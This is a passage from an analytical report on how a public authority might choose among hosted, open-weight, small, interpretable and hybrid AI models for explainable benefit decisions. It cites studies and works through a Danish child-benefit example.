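|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted frontier model | Tests with altered input, counterfactuals, written explanations | Often varies; the supplier can change or withdraw it | Leave the authority | The authority cannot look inside |
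| Open-weight general model, run locally | The same, plus gradients, attention weights and studies of neurons | Fixed version; repeatable with suitable server software | Stay in-house | Needs hardware and skilled staff |
| Small model trained for one task | The same as a local general model, plus influence scores for the authority's own training cases | Fixed version; scores vary very little | Stay in-house | Learns the faults of old decisions and writes no letters |
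| Model interpretable by design | People can read the model itself | Fully repeatable | Stay in-house | Cannot read free text |
| Hybrid system | The rules it applied and the sources it found, plus whatever its language model permits | Depends on the language model | Depend on the language model | More parts can fail |

With a hosted frontier model, the authority can see only the model's inputs and outputs. This is enough for postcode tests and counterfactuals, and for SHAP or LIME if the model returns a score. These methods need many runs for each application, so costs add up and random variation between runs makes the result less clear.

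An open-weight model permits many more explanation methods. Five of the seven word-scoring methods in the human rights study by Namazov and colleagues need attention weights, gradients or other values from inside the model. But more methods do not guarantee better explanations, and lawyers rejected most of the passages in that study. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work with such methods. The interviewees mainly wanted faithful, simple explanations, and 73 percent were dissatisfied with what they had. Access to the parameters is therefore most useful to auditors and rarely produces text suitable for a letter to Parent A.

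A small model such as BERT can learn one task from the authority's own files. The authority knows which past decisions the model learned from and can estimate how much each of them influenced a score. Small models' results also vary less in practice, because they compute a score without picking tokens at random. A rounding difference can change the result only when the score is almost exactly at the threshold. A newer model isn't automatically better for such a task. Namazov and colleagues also tried the more recent Legal-Longformer and ModernBERT, but LEGAL-BERT from 2020 predicted the outcomes best.

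Decision trees, short lists of if-then rules and points formulas are interpretable by design, so an official can compare every condition with the statute. They are not language models, and they work with facts already entered in a table. A person or a language model first has to read the doctor's statement and enter "nine months". If the doctor actually predicted nineteen, even a clear rule will give the wrong result.

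In a hybrid system, the language model reads and writes text, explicit rules can check whether the facts in a draft support its outcome, and a store of documents supplies sources. The language model remains as opaque as before. Wehnert (2023), in *Justifiable Artificial Intelligence*, accepts this and proposes that the system should justify its claims without explaining the model. A search module looks for passages in trusted documents, another program classifies each passage as supporting or contradicting the claim, and the user sees both kinds. For the boy with epilepsy, the caseworker would see the school's report about his attendance next to the doctor's description of his seizures. Wehnert does not test the design and notes that both the search and the classification can make mistakes.

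### What researchers and authorities have chosen

According to the University of Bergen, the Norwegian-Danish research project LEXplain plans a hybrid of language models, expert systems and a database of past cases. The language models include OpenAI's GPT-4 and open models, particularly the Norwegian NorGPT and NorBERT. The expert systems are built on legal knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked legal concepts and provisions. For these, the project will use Norway's Lovdata and Denmark's Retsinformation because they contain the authoritative wording of the law.

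The project combines them because opaque algorithms conflict with transparent reasoning, accountability and explanations that are relevant to the case. Legislation and past practice are supposed to supply the structure that a language model lacks. The Norwegian models presumably also handle Norwegian better, but the project works with Danish authorities too and will have to check how well these models handle Danish. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models. This matters little if the researchers can replace it without rebuilding the other parts, which is a practical advantage of a hybrid.

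A child welfare agency in Canada was concerned that some families stayed in its system for too long, and wanted to know which of its casenotes showed work towards the goals in a family's service plan. The notes were too sensitive to send to an outside service, so *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which takes up 4.9 gigabytes and runs offline on an ordinary computer. One of the researchers labelled 6,031 notes from 100 families by hand and discussed the ambiguous ones with colleagues at the agency.

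Agreement between the model and these labels, measured as Cohen's kappa, was 0.60 for the shortest cases, 0.40 for cases that lasted about eight months to a year, and 0.47 for the longest. In the cases of eight months to a year, the model marked 47 percent of the irrelevant notes as relevant, compared with 26.5 percent in the shortest cases. It also missed relevant notes because it failed to interpret hospital abbreviations or local terms such as "Form 1", which concerns mental health care. The researchers had replaced all names with general labels, so the model often could not identify which parent a note was about.

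Moon and colleagues did not run a larger model on the same notes, so their results do not show how much accuracy the agency gave up for confidentiality. Some of the disagreement would remain with any model. In one case, the plan was to find a mediator for the separated parents, but the caseworker reluctantly mediated herself, and even agency staff could see arguments for and against counting this as progress.

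The Danish Business Authority, which registers companies and checks their accounts, chose its models according to how easily staff could check the output. *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020) describes two of its systems. To flag new companies that might be fraudulent, the authority used gradient boosting, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. It rejected a deep neural network as too complex to explain, because caseworkers had to understand why the model had flagged a company. It used a neural network to find unsigned documents, since a caseworker can look at the page and see whether there is a signature. One of its data scientists said that the harder it is for a caseworker to see the right answer, the more important it is that the algorithm's output can be explained.

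A later study of the same authority, *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the authority limited models that nobody could fully explain. The authority divided the work into small tasks with one model for each. It retrained models only at planned times and used none that learn continuously. After a tester found that the signature model accepted a photograph of a wooden toy animal as a signed document, the authority added a filter that passes only pictures of documents. Caseworkers could raise or lower a model's threshold or switch it off, and a person always made the final decision.

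A team leader at the authority believed that, because of this last rule, it legally had to present only the human's decision in court. The 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment made that view riskier, because it held that a score can count as the decision if the official draws strongly on it. Both studies rely mainly on interviews with people who built or used the systems, and did not measure how often caseworkers corrected the models. The systems were not generative language models, but the authority's principle applies to them too. Checking whether a quotation appears in a doctor's statement is like looking for a signature, while judging whether epilepsy is serious is like judging whether a company is a fraud.

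### Do authorities have to trade accuracy for explainability?

Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* describes a trade-off between accuracy and explainability as common with neural networks. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. The two positions are compatible, since the trade-off can be common without being necessary.

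*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared two types of model that researchers consider interpretable with two that they consider black boxes. The models performed two public tasks, predicting which Portuguese students were at risk of failing and estimating house prices for tax inspections in Washington State. On general measures of accuracy, both kinds did about equally well. The black boxes did better only on measures tailored to the task, such as the share of correct predictions among the 25 percent of cases with the highest scores. This exception matters to a municipality that has time to examine only a quarter of its files, because it needs the predictions for that quarter to be right.

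Participants then had to predict a model's output and identify the most important factor in it. They did no better with the interpretable models, and they did best on both tasks with black boxes. For example, people often chose the factor at the top of a decision tree even when another mattered more. So a model that experts call interpretable may not be easier for users to understand. However, the study did not ask participants to check whether a model was lawful. To check that, an auditor needs to see every condition, including one about postcodes, and a short rule list shows them all.

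The Danish Business Authority's chief data scientist reported that requiring transparency had usually reduced accuracy very little, but gave no figures. The authority's choice of gradient boosting also shows how loosely people use the word "explainable". Gradient boosting combines so many trees that no one can follow them all, and Bell and colleagues classify random forests, which also combine many trees, as black boxes.

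Most of this evidence comes from data in tables, while an application for Parent A's benefit consists largely of letters and reports. If the most capable model is available only as a hosted service, an authority that needs a model to read these documents may have to weigh capability against access. It would have to measure the difference in capability on its own files, because a general benchmark does not test whether a model can apply section 87 of the Children's Act in Danish.

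An authority may also be unable to run a model that it can download. Suzuki ran Gemma, which has 31 billion parameters, on a single graphics processor. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, roughly 200 times as much as the model in the child welfare study. Few municipalities would buy such equipment. A national IT agency could run the model for all of them, which would keep the files within the public sector and let every municipality use the same tested version.

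Accuracy is also hard to define where the law leaves room for judgement. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that GPT-4o agreed with the court in 53.9 percent of answers and Gemini 1.5 in 46.4 percent. Neither figure differs clearly from chance, because the 10,000 answers from each model concern only 500 questions, for which the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme present the first figure as slightly better than chance, but they treat all 10,000 answers as independent. Results near chance are unsurprising, since the judges in these cases had disagreed too. Because of that disagreement, an authority cannot choose a model for close cases simply by counting how often it matches old decisions.

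### Choosing models for Parent A's case

The Danish Business Authority's principle suggests a different choice for each task, depending on how easily the caseworker can check the result.

The municipality could search for similar cases with a small or medium-sized open-weight model on its own server. The caseworker can judge each match by reading it, so the search needs no explanation. The files contain children's health data, which is a good reason to keep them in-house. Many large databases save time by comparing a new text with only some of the old ones, but Suzuki found that this approximate search can make the results vary. With about 10,000 past decisions, as in the LEGALESE trial, a computer can compare the new text with all of them almost immediately.

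The trial's main difficulty was that two texts can be similar and still differ on the decisive point. A local general model could go through the old decisions and note which condition decided each one, such as duration, severity or the need for care at home. Caseworkers would check a sample of these notes, and the search would then prioritise cases with the same issue. The municipality should also exclude place names and mark decisions made under earlier rules.

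Assessment needs the strictest limits. Duration is the easiest part to assess. An open-weight model can find the doctor's forecast and quote it with its date, the caseworker can confirm it, and an explicit rule can compare the number of months with twelve. Every step is visible, so this arrangement would satisfy even those who think the authority must explain the system.

No model in the comparison can decide whether the boy's epilepsy is serious and let the caseworker verify the answer at a glance. A recommendation from a hosted model would be the worst choice, because it could change from one run to the next and nobody could inspect what caused it. The municipality would do better to have a local model collect the evidence on both sides, as Wehnert proposes, and leave the weighing to the caseworker. If it still wants a score to decide which files to handle first, it should use a rule list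 or a small model trained on decisions that lawyers have checked. Before anyone sees the score, it should test whether postcodes, schools or clinics influence it.

For drafting, the caseworker first records her decision and reasons, and the model only words them. She can compare every sentence with her own notes, so the municipality has little need to inspect the model. Small variations between runs do no harm because the letter she approves goes into the file. Good Danish and accurate use of the supplied rules matter most. A hosted frontier model is therefore acceptable if the municipality can lawfully send it the child's data. Replacing names would reduce the privacy risk, and the child welfare study suggests using distinct labels, such as "the mother" and "the school doctor", so that the model can tell people apart.

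The municipality could choose between a hosted model and a local one by running a blind comparison. Both models would draft letters for the same 100 closed cases from the same recorded reasons, and caseworkers would count the errors in each letter and the minutes they needed to correct it. If the local model's letters each took only a minute longer to correct, 1,000 letters a year would add about 17 hours of work, which is little extra work for keeping the families' health data on the municipality's own server.
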